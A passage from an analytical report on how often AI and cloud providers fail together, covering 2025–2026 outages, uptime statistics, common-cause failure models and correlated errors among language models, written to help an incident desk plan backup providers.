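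People also improvise under pressure. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies after the Cloudflare outage, including whether staff moved work to personal devices or opened new supplier accounts "just for now". Such workarounds may restore service but leave new weaknesses, so it is better to approve alternatives before an outage.

### When a backup in another place works

Some customers came through the AWS outage fairly well because they kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions. They could still read and write data there, although changes were slow to pass to and from Virginia. The copies were back in sync within minutes of the repair. This worked because the other regions had their own DynamoDB addresses and did not depend on the deleted one. Distance alone is not enough, however, and some AWS customers outside Virginia could not sign in.

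Azure Front Door kept a "last known good" copy of its settings for use after a bad release. Because the faulty data had passed every check, the system recorded it as good and overwrote the older copy, so the backup had the same fault. A fallback that updates automatically alongside the main system can fail in the same way.

Spare capacity can also fail. On 20 October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut power to one of the three zones in Google's London region. Engineers had disconnected the other main power line for repairs. Two controllers should have started the generators, but both ran identical logic, and voltage on the disconnected line caused both to register wrongly that the site still had power. The batteries ran out within minutes.

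Work then moved to the remaining zones, and the sudden demand overwhelmed some services there. Google Cloud (2026) reports that some customers' failovers failed because there was too little capacity. One database service took up to 95 minutes to begin switching because notices of the failure arrived late. The main disruption lasted 6 hours 8 minutes. Each customer's plan may have been sound on its own, but many customers were relying on the same spare machines.

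### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres

AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran launched the drones in early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing it. Kahn (2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

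Spreading work across zones, the usual precaution, did not protect customers from this damage. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, along with one in Bahrain. AWS designs its zones so that a local accident, such as a fire, will not stop more than one, but an attacker can target several, and customers had not prepared for that.

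Repair was also much slower than after the accidental faults. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that at the end of April AWS still expected repairs to take several months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE. AWS advised customers to move what they could to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. In September it gave up on part of the repair. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline.

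Customers were responsible for keeping their own remote backups, so their losses depended on whether they had set them up before the war. Doing so may not have been simple. If a regulator requires a bank to keep customer data inside the country, the bank cannot put a copy in Frankfurt without permission, and a second site in the same country may be within range of the same drones.

For crisis planning, the Gulf case is more worrying than any of the accidents because the emergency and the outage had the same cause. People in the region had extra reasons to need money and information while banking and payment services were failing. A bank that had estimated its risk from years of ordinary outages would have badly underestimated how many sites it could lose and for how long.

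### Estimates of the cost

The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud failures. It estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Health care and banking lost the most, about $1.9 billion and $1.15 billion. Parametrix modelled these losses from the companies' dependence on the software and their likely loss of income, rather than adding up actual costs.

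CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, estimated that insurers worldwide would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. This is compatible with Parametrix's figure, because Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. Many policies pay only after a service has been down for a set number of hours. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at about $500 million over five days, but it was seeking compensation from CrowdStrike, which gave it a reason to estimate high.

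Estimates for the AWS outage are even less precise. CyberCube's early estimate of insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million, a factor of about 15. All these figures are of little use for estimating the harm from losing a crisis tool, because they mostly measure interrupted business on an otherwise ordinary day. If an intruder is already inside a bank's systems, the harm from losing the tool is the extra damage the intruder does before staff find another way to respond.

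### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The comparison with cloud outages is strongest for the shared layers around a model, such as the access service. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter on Google's cloud caused errors across all the Gemini models offered there, so switching from one Gemini model to another would not have helped customers.

AI users also face much the same questions about recovery tools and spare capacity. An incident desk should know whether it can reach its fallback without signing in through the failed provider, and whether the alternative provider could serve everyone who planned to switch to it if they all did so on the same day. London's customers had trouble finding spare ordinary servers, and the specialised chips that run large models may be even harder to find at short notice.

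These outages are a weaker guide to how long an AI failure will last. Most of the accidental ones ended within a day, although repairing individual computers after CrowdStrike's update took much longer. The suppliers all badly wanted to restore service, whereas an AI provider that has switched off a model because it behaved dangerously may want to keep it off until it understands why. A government order can also keep a model unavailable when every machine is working, as in the three-week withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The Gulf attacks are a better guide to how long such a gap might last, although, unlike an order, they destroyed buildings.

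These cases can't provide a failure rate either. They are well known because they were unusually large, and a list of famous outages leaves out all the days when the same services worked. They do show that certain kinds of joint failure can happen and how those failures spread.

Cloud failures are also easier to notice. A missing database usually produces an error message, whereas a model that has got worse still produces fluent answers. Part of the Cloudflare outage was hard to notice in the same way. Customers on an older version of its software saw no errors, but the system gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so those who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. A model that began marking dangerous alerts as harmless could be more damaging than one that stopped working, because staff would have no obvious reason to switch to a fallback.

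Switching AI models also differs from switching cloud regions. To move a banking service to another region, a firm needs an up-to-date copy of its data there, which may take a lot of time and money to maintain. Once the copy is in place, the same software should give the same results. With an AI model there may be very little data to move, and the incident desk could send its next security alert to another provider within minutes. But the new model may rank the alerts differently, fail to follow instructions written for the old one correctly, or refuse to analyse malicious code. The desk can find these problems beforehand by running both models on alerts from past incidents. If it waits until the main model fails, it will have to test the new one during an attack, with no reliable answers to compare against.

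## What outages at AI providers show

Outages at AI providers are harder to study than cloud outages because AI companies explain fewer of them in detail. This lack of detail matters most for a morning in September 2026 when three competing services failed at the same time.

### Three outages on 3 September 2026

The services were Anthropic's Claude, SpaceX's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status updates from that day, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's. WIRED obtained a statement from OpenAI and recorded SpaceX's updates. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

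| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:26 | Anthropic posts its first notice |
| 13:30 | SpaceX reports that Grok is down on all its platforms |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 13:50 | Anthropic lists the affected models, which include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool |
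| 14:58 | OpenAI posts its first notice |
| 15:17 | OpenAI has a fix in place, according to its spokesperson |
| 15:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are still failing |
| 15:50 | OpenAI announces the fix on its status page |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 17:05 | SpaceX marks Grok's incident as resolved |

Software that used these models failed too. Cursor, a coding tool, confirmed an outage that 9to5Google attributed to the failures of Claude and Grok. The Claude and Grok APIs both had problems, but OpenAI's may not have. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI's incident covered 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex. A bank's security tool, which would normally use an API, may therefore have lost access to only two of the three services that were down for chatbot users.

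None of the companies explained much. OpenAI did not say what had caused its routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier. Anthropic also declined to comment to WIRED. Six days earlier, it had blamed a different fault on "an upstream cloud provider". SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for an outage at its Memphis computing centre, but did not say what had failed or who those partners were, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

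Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's status updates give a cause, though OpenAI has since marked its incident "Write-up published". Anthropic's updates end with the repair.

### How long all three were down

The most quoted figure for the overlap is 93 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated it from the companies' incident records. The 93 minutes run from 14:43, when OpenAI's fault began, to 16:16, when Claude recovered. Ticong counted ChatGPT as down throughout because OpenAI did not close its incident until 16:55.

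But providers often keep an incident open after a repair to check that the fix holds. OpenAI's spokesperson said the fix was in place by about 15:17, 34 minutes after the fault began. If ChatGPT worked normally from then on, all three services were down together for 34 minutes.

That figure may be too low. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had applied its fix, but the status page still showed "degraded performance" when the reporter checked it. The overlap was probably between the two figures, and it depended on the model. If Anthropic's 15:25 update was right, all three services were down at once for at most 42 minutes for customers using any Claude model except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

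The difference could matter to the fictional bank's incident desk, which must isolate infected machines within an hour. Suppose the desk normally sorted its alerts with Claude Opus 5 and switched to ChatGPT at 13:30. It would have lost ChatGPT too at 14:43. The desk could have managed a gap of 34 minutes but not one of 93.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

Observers at first suspected the large cloud and network companies. 9to5Google suggested that Microsoft Azure was the cause, because all three providers used it and complaints about it were rising. Others blamed Cloudflare, which told ITPro that its services were "operating normally" and that any report to the contrary was wrong (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

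Microsoft's denial was less direct. Its public dashboard showed no broad Azure outage, and Notebookcheck found no entry in its incident history for the East US region, which much of the coverage had blamed. That history mainly collects reviews of larger incidents, so a small fault might not appear there. Microsoft's email service had a fault at around the same time, The Express Tribune (2026) reports, and some complaints about Azure may have been about email.

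A shared data centre is a more plausible link between Claude and Grok, which failed within seven minutes of each other. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 in Memphis from SpaceX, so SpaceX is an obvious candidate for one of the "compute partners". But the lease covers all the computing capacity at that site, so a fault in those chips alone should not have stopped Grok. The fault may have been in power or network equipment that served both companies, or Memphis may have affected only Grok and some other partner. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work to its other suppliers or was fixing a separate problem.

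Memphis is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's outage, which began 80 minutes after Claude's and which OpenAI attributed to a routing error. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, warns that software can also overload the remaining service, just when everyone needs it, by automatically retrying requests or sending them to another provider.

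The order of events fits this theory, but the delay fits less well. Software can switch within seconds, and most people would presumably try another chatbot within minutes. ChatGPT also seems too big for the newcomers to have made much difference. On Downdetector, a site where users report problems, complaints peaked at about 1,400 for Claude, 1,200 for Grok and more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck. Complaints are a crude measure of the number of users and an even worse measure of traffic from software. Still, extra users are more likely to have aggravated ChatGPT's routing error than to have caused the outage.

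A better hint that users switched providers comes from Google's Gemini. Tauschek cites an Ars Technica report that outside monitoring found a rise in failures on Gemini's API between about 14:45 and 15:15, almost exactly when OpenAI says its routing error occurred. Users leaving ChatGPT could have caused the rise, but so could a network fault affecting both companies. Google never confirmed an incident.

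Coincidence is a defensible explanation. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July, 19 in August and five in the first three days of September, Notebookcheck reports. ChatGPT had already failed that Monday, according to Rigsby in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) describes an earlier overlap on 20 April. Services that fail this often will sometimes fail at the same time, although chance produces an overlap of three much less often than an overlap of two.

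The evidence is compatible with a fault in Memphis that stopped Grok and possibly Claude, followed by an unrelated error at OpenAI, but no company has confirmed this. The cause made no difference that morning to a bank that lost both its main tool and its fallback, but the bank needs to know it to judge the risk of a repeat. If Claude and Grok failed because they relied on the same building, they could easily fail together again, and the bank should not use one as the fallback for the other. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that without an established cause, customers cannot assess how dependent they are on one supplier or how likely a repeat is.

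### When users did move

Claude's outage on 2 March 2026 is clearer evidence that an influx of users can overload a provider. In the days before, OpenAI had agreed to let US defence networks use its models, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. Anthropic had reportedly turned down similar military work. Claude rose to the top of app store rankings, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*.

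Errors began at around 5 am in New York on the Monday, peaked shortly after 6 am and mostly ended later that morning. Users could not load Claude on the web or their phones, and some coding tools failed. Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand". About 17 hours after the first errors, Anthropic was investigating errors again, according to its *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026). Its first updates on the second incident gave no cause, so that incident may have been unrelated to the surge in demand.

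The March outage differs from an emergency in two ways. First, people were leaving ChatGPT in protest, not because it had failed, so they arrived over several days. An outage at a large provider could send its customers elsewhere within minutes. Second, Tom's Guide reports that the API was mostly unaffected. The overload seems to have been in the services used by the public, so a bank's software might have kept working. But during an outage at a rival, much of the extra demand would come from software through the API.

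An older case fits the emergency pattern better. Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* reports that during a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity showed visitors a notice with the words "reached our capacity". Perplexity did not say where the visitors had come from. It is reasonable to suspect that they came from ChatGPT, but the notice may have been a standard message for any failure.

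### Two failures at OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI's reports on two outages in July are more useful than anything published about 3 September, because they explain how each failure developed.

The simpler outage happened on 14 July, after OpenAI changed the settings that divide web traffic among its machines. The change sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. This overloaded those machines, and some users could not load ChatGPT or sign in. Engineers reversed the change, and service recovered after about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

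OpenAI had enough machines that afternoon, but traffic was not reaching them. A provider could cause the same problem in an emergency by moving customers away from a damaged site too quickly. Among other fixes, OpenAI said it was adding limits on how much traffic staff can shift at once during staged changes.

The outage on 23 July began outside the company and lasted much longer:

1. At 14:44 UTC a maintenance system at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers removed network routes from more equipment than intended. Traffic could no longer move normally into and out of one region.
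2. About an hour later, OpenAI's engineers began to move traffic away from that region.
3. By about 18:26 the supplier had reversed the change and restored the region's connections.
4. The supplier's automatic defences then began to drop traffic in other regions. These defences protect against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with requests.
5. Engineers at both companies worked together to lift the blocks and raise network limits. Everything was working again by about 21:26.

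OpenAI does not explain why the defences reacted. Presumably the traffic OpenAI had moved, or the rush of retries after the repair, looked like an attack. A real emergency could produce the same pattern if many security teams sent unusually many requests at once. The whole disruption lasted 6 hours 42 minutes, so the fictional bank could have exceeded its four-hour limit for sorting alerts even though the supplier repaired the original fault within four hours.

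OpenAI does not name the supplier, but it was very probably Microsoft, because Azure's West US region had an outage with the same cause on the same day. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that the outage began at 14:44 UTC and the network was repaired at 18:26, the same times OpenAI gives.

Microsoft's review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), explains why the company's safeguards didn't stop the fault. Technicians needed to repair one optical device, but faulty software extended the job to every such device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check should have confirmed that one of two redundant paths would remain open, but it examined each device separately and approved them all. An automatic system then tried to reverse the change but failed because it depended on the connection the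 change had cut.

The West US outage also affected security tools. Microsoft's list of affected services included Sentinel, which many security teams use to collect and investigate alerts. Wiz, which looks for weaknesses in customers' cloud systems, reported problems with its portal and API. A team that used Sentinel for its alerts and an OpenAI model to interpret them could have lost both because of one maintenance error. A map that lists only the AI tool and its fallback would not show that risk.

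Maintenance on cloud infrastructure had already caused two smaller outages at OpenAI that week. According to OpenAI, maintenance on 19 July reduced the capacity of an internal service in one region, and some ChatGPT conversations would not load for about an hour. OpenAI also reports that maintenance on 21 July disrupted a database used for signing in, though people already signed in could carry on and the API was not directly affected. An incident desk with ChatGPT as its fallback would have been better off that day if it had signed in before its main tool failed.

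Automatic protection also prolonged an outage at Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. On 29 September 2026, during peak hours in Sweden, Microsoft updated an internal service and cleared its stored account information. Requests for that information rose to about 20 times their normal level and overwhelmed another service. Each copy of the overwhelmed service had to connect to a database to pass its health check. Copies that could not connect restarted automatically, which left fewer to handle the load. Services that relied on them added to the load by repeating their requests. Adding copies and computing power had little effect. The outage lasted almost six hours and ended only after engineers removed the database connection from the health check.

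### Counting complaints

These cases show how AI services fail, but not how often. In the most widely reported attempt to measure the trend, Ookla, which runs Downdetector, analysed complaints from US users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It counted each day on which a service received more than ten times its median daily complaints as a *disruption day*. The total across four services rose from six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026).

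Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. Gemini had seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

More users produce more complaints about the same fault, so the increase in counted days does not show that AI services had become more than eight times as likely to fail. Suppose a service's median is 50 complaints a day and one user in 1,000 complains during an outage. The same outage would produce 200 complaints if the service had 200,000 users and 2,000 if it had two million. Ookla would count the day only with the larger number, which is 40 times the median rather than four times.

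Comparing each service with its own median corrects for user growth only if the median rises with the number of users. Claude received almost no complaints until mid-July 2025, about 40% of the way through the study. If Ookla used a single median for the whole period, those months would have kept it low, and many later days would have passed the threshold easily. Calculating a new median each quarter would reduce the problem but not remove it, because Claude was growing so fast. Complaints about it nearly tripled from February to March 2026.

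For large services, the bias is toward undercounting disruptions. ChatGPT's median in April 2026 was 1,166 complaints a day, so on that basis a day would have needed more than 11,660 complaints to count as a disruption day. Its two disruption days therefore do not mean that it failed one-twentieth as often as Claude.

Ookla's most convincing finding is that ChatGPT's service improved on ordinary days. Users filed a median of 2,157 complaints a day in April 2025. A year later the median had fallen by 46%, even though OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users and growth in users should have pushed complaints up. However, people may have become less inclined to report small problems, and the median barely reflects rare, severe outages. ChatGPT had the largest single spike in the study, with about 68,000 complaints on 2 December 2025.

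### What published uptime leaves out

Growing user numbers don't distort providers' own uptime figures, because these measure the share of time a service was available. Notebookcheck collected the figures for the previous 90 days on 4 September 2026, the day after the triple outage. The last column converts each percentage into time.

| Service | Uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7 h 47 min |
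| OpenAI API | 99.94% | 1 h 18 min |
| Codex | 100% | None |
| Claude website and apps | 99.4% | 12 h 58 min |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10 h 48 min |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12 h 6 min |
| Claude Cowork | 99.43% | 12 h 19 min |

By these figures, Claude was unavailable for about 1.7 times as long as ChatGPT, a much smaller gap than Ookla's count of 39 disruption days to two. The periods differ, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from how Ookla counted.

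Published uptime figures can hide failures that affect only some customers. OpenAI reported 100% uptime for Codex over 90 days that included 3 September and three July incidents in which some users could not use Codex or sign in to it. Its API figure equates to 78 minutes of downtime, although some API users had errors at times over more than six and a half hours on 23 July alone. Both companies say their figures are averages across all types of customer and all models, so a failure that stops a tenth of customers for ten hours may add an hour or less to the published downtime.

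For an incident desk, the length of each interruption matters more than the total downtime. Thirteen hours of downtime in a quarter could be about a hundred eight-minute interruptions, which a desk with a four-hour limit could wait out, or a single thirteen-hour outage, which it could not. The published percentage would be the same in both cases.

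## Estimating how often a provider and its backup fail together

Uptime figures describe one provider at a time. To judge a backup, a bank needs an estimate of how often both providers are down at once. Call the share of time that the main provider is down *p*, and the chance that the backup is down at those moments *q*. Then:

joint downtime = p × q

Suppose p is 0.5%, about what Anthropic reported for its API in the summer of 2026. A year has 8,760 hours, so the main provider is down for about 44 of them. If the backup is equally reliable and fails independently, q is 0.5% too, and the bank can use neither provider for about 13 minutes a year.

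Those 13 minutes a year are an average over many years. If each outage lasts three hours, two that overlap by chance will overlap for 90 minutes on average, so the bank would face one 90-minute gap about every seven years. That is longer than the hour the fictional bank's desk has to isolate infected machines.

### Choosing values for p and q

The value of p depends heavily on what counts as an outage. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure companies from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic's developer services had 303 disruptions of one to 24 hours, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI's had 175, totaling 887 hours. Each total is just over 5% of the period, ten times the figure above, presumably because many of the disruptions affected only some models or customers. With p and q both at 5%, two independent providers are down together for 22 hours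 a year rather than 13 minutes. A desk can find out which figure applies to it by logging its own failed requests.

No provider publishes q, but downtime figures set an upper limit on it. Two providers can't be down together for longer than the more reliable one is down in total. OpenAI's published figure for its API implies about five hours of downtime a year. If that figure is right, a bank with a p of 0.5% and OpenAI as its backup has a q of at most 12%.

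A backup can also be running but unavailable to the desk because nobody has set up an account or tested the connection. If one in ten attempts to switch fails for such reasons, q is at least 10%, however reliable the second provider is. Wu's study gives indirect evidence that many users have no working substitute. It followed people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of them releasing a new program fell by about a third, then recovered within days. Programs already in use kept trading because they don't use a language model. Wu could not see who had switched providers, and a trader can often wait a day, so the finding is better evidence of users' habits than of what an incident desk could do if it had to.

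### Allowing for a common cause

Reliability engineers have a simple way to add common causes to this estimate. K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model* in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used method across industries. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures whose cause disables the other components too. Applied to downtime, the model gives:

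joint downtime ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is time lost to common causes, and the second is time lost to coincidental failures. If p is 0.5% and β is 10%, common causes account for 4.4 hours a year and coincidence for 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, about 21 times the estimate for independent providers, and q is slightly over 10%.

Adding a third provider barely helps in this model. It cuts the 11 minutes of coincidental failure to a few seconds but doesn't change the 4.4 hours, because the model treats every common cause as disabling every provider. That is about right if the third option is another service on the same cloud, but too pessimistic if it is a downloaded AI model on the bank's own machines, which a fault at a cloud company would not affect.

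Choosing β is the hard part. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions that yields values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment. Humphreys's older checklist, from 1987, yields values from 0.1% to 30% and gives the most weight to operating procedures, followed by physical separation. Rausand and Lundteigen remark that the scores in the IEC checklist seem rather arbitrary. Both checklists were also written for equipment inside a plant, where an engineer can move a sensor or change a valve, but a bank has no such control over its AI providers.

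Published causes of disruptions are weak evidence for estimating β. Wu attributes 27% of disruptions with a stated cause to an upstream cloud supplier and 19% to overload. But 95% of the companies' status reports gave no root cause, and a cloud fault raises β only if the backup depends on the same cloud. A β of 10% is a reasonable assumption for planning, but it is not based on measurement.

Nuclear engineers have long had the same shortage of data. According to guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, multiple failures are too rare for one plant to estimate their probability from its own records. Engineers therefore pool events from many plants and assess how each would have affected their own. An incident desk could do the same with documented outages. If it reviewed 50 and judged that four would have stopped both its main provider and its backup, it would have a β of 8% and, more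 usefully, a list of the four causes.

Beta was designed for counting failures, so applying it to hours of downtime assumes that common-cause outages last as long as others. They may last much longer, as the outages caused by drone strikes in the Gulf did. If a tenth of outages have a common cause but last five times as long as the rest, they make up 36% of the downtime.

If a provider has 15 three-hour outages a year and β is 10%, it and its backup would fail together one or two times a year. If attacks come at random, a desk that spends 24 hours responding to one has about a 1 in 200 chance of facing a joint outage. Many banks would accept that risk. But the estimate assumes that attacks and outages are unrelated, and an AI-caused incident could raise both p and q.

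### When the first outage overloads the backup

The beta factor leaves out *cascading failures*, in which one provider goes down and its customers overwhelm a second one. The IAEA, like Rausand and Lundteigen, separates these from common-cause failures because the first failure causes the second. A desk that takes β from an engineering checklist has to add the risk of cascades itself.

Suppose three fictional AI providers serve the whole market, and each has 20% more capacity than it normally uses. Alder, the largest, fails, and half its users move to the other two in proportion to their size.

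| Provider | Normal demand | Capacity | Demand after Alder fails | Demand as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | 60 | – | – |
| Birch | 30 | 36 | 45 | 125% |
| Cedar | 20 | 24 | 30 | 125% |

If Alder fails and half of its users move to Birch and Cedar, both are overloaded and have to refuse a fifth of their requests. Birch and Cedar have 10 units to spare between them, so they run out of capacity once more than a fifth of Alder's 50 units arrive.

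q depends heavily on the size of the failed provider. If Cedar fails and half its users move, demand on the other two rises by only 12.5%, which they can absorb. In this market, a desk that normally uses Cedar and keeps Alder in reserve therefore has a lower q than a desk that does the opposite, even though both use the same two companies.

Automatic retries added to the load in September's Azure OpenAI outage, and they can be hard to spot. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that pass requests to several AI providers, describes a "retry storm" that standard monitoring tools missed. If overload disables the backup during a tenth of the main provider's downtime, on top of a β of 10%, joint downtime roughly doubles to nearly nine hours a year.

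The example assumes that users switch providers freely and that providers treat new and existing customers alike. In practice, many users would wait instead of switching, and a provider might serve customers with reserved capacity first.

### Whether chance could explain three outages at once

The triple outage of 3 September 2026 allows a crude test of whether providers fail independently. If Claude, Grok and ChatGPT each had 15 three-hour outages a year at random times, each would be down for 45 hours, or 0.51% of the year. The share of the year when all three were down together would be 0.51% cubed, or about four seconds. A random overlap of three such outages lasts an hour on average, so it should happen about once in 800 years.

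This figure would almost rule out coincidence if its assumptions were right, but it is very sensitive to them. It assumes that outages occur at random times, but they probably cluster in working hours, when demand peaks and engineers release changes. If all outages fell in the same half of the week, a triple overlap would be four times as frequent, or about once in 200 years.

Counting partial outages changes the answer much more. If we use Wu's totals for Anthropic and OpenAI, and assume that Grok had an average share of the disruptions at the six other non-Chinese developers in the registry, disruptions at all three would overlap by chance about once in eight years. With the clustering included, they would overlap about once in two years.

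These three companies were also picked only after their failures overlapped. Six large providers can form 20 different groups of three, and an overlap in any of them would have made the news and prompted the same calculation.

So the triple outage is weak evidence against independence. It is more suspicious that the Claude and Grok outages started seven minutes apart. Even with Wu's high counts, two random outages at those companies would start that close together only about once in 18 years, though this coincidence was also noticed afterwards. One way to treat such cases is to follow the IAEA's guidance that engineers should not assume failures close together in time are fully independent, and should record them as potential common-cause failures until they know more.

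Wu's registry also allows a broader check that does not depend on a single morning. It lists 709 disruptions at 17 model developers, totaling 2,586 hours. Those within the main study period cover 2,215 distinct hours, so overlaps can account for at most about 370 hours. If the companies had failed independently, their disruptions would have overlapped for roughly 155 hours. Failures therefore coincided at most 2.4 times as often as chance would predict, and probably less, because the 370 hours include overlapping incidents at the same company and disruptions outside the study period.

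If that ratio held for Anthropic and OpenAI, q would be at most about 13%, compared with 5.5% if their failures were independent. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary outages. But the average includes many pairs with little in common, such as a Chinese developer and an American one. Two providers that rent the same building could fail together much more often.

### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

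A backup that is running may still repeat the main model's mistakes. Let p now be the share of cases that the main model gets wrong, and q the chance that the backup is also wrong in such a case.

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

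Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching was not the explanation. Several students had made the same subtle geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points can form a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson limited the result to this one application and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than theory predicts.

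Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200-test screen. On a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, using a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

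Voting still reduced average failures per million tests from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. But a single very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and in most groups the other two outvoted it. Voting was less effective against the shared error, and the worst groups still failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program on its own. As in the beta-factor pattern, redundancy removed the isolated faults and left the common ones.

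That result comes from only one specification, but a larger study found a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages. Voting among three or five programs gave only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when all the programs came from one model. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures were also more correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which suggests that a q measured on routine work will be too low for an emergency.

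### Shared errors in language models

Most evidence about language models' answers comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

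This measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from q. A responder needs to know that too, because two different wrong answers are at least a warning. The random baseline favors the researchers' case, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would cluster on them as well.

The newest work mostly confirms the pattern in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

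Measuring models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on hard mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the errors of each pair. The 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Faulty answer keys may also inflate results like these. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models, includes a question that every model answered D, though the official answer is B.

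Correlations between models' errors vary so much by task that no single value of q can be right for all of them. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, while eight weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. The higher correlation among weaker models conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors. This may be partly because the two best models made too few errors to show much correlation.

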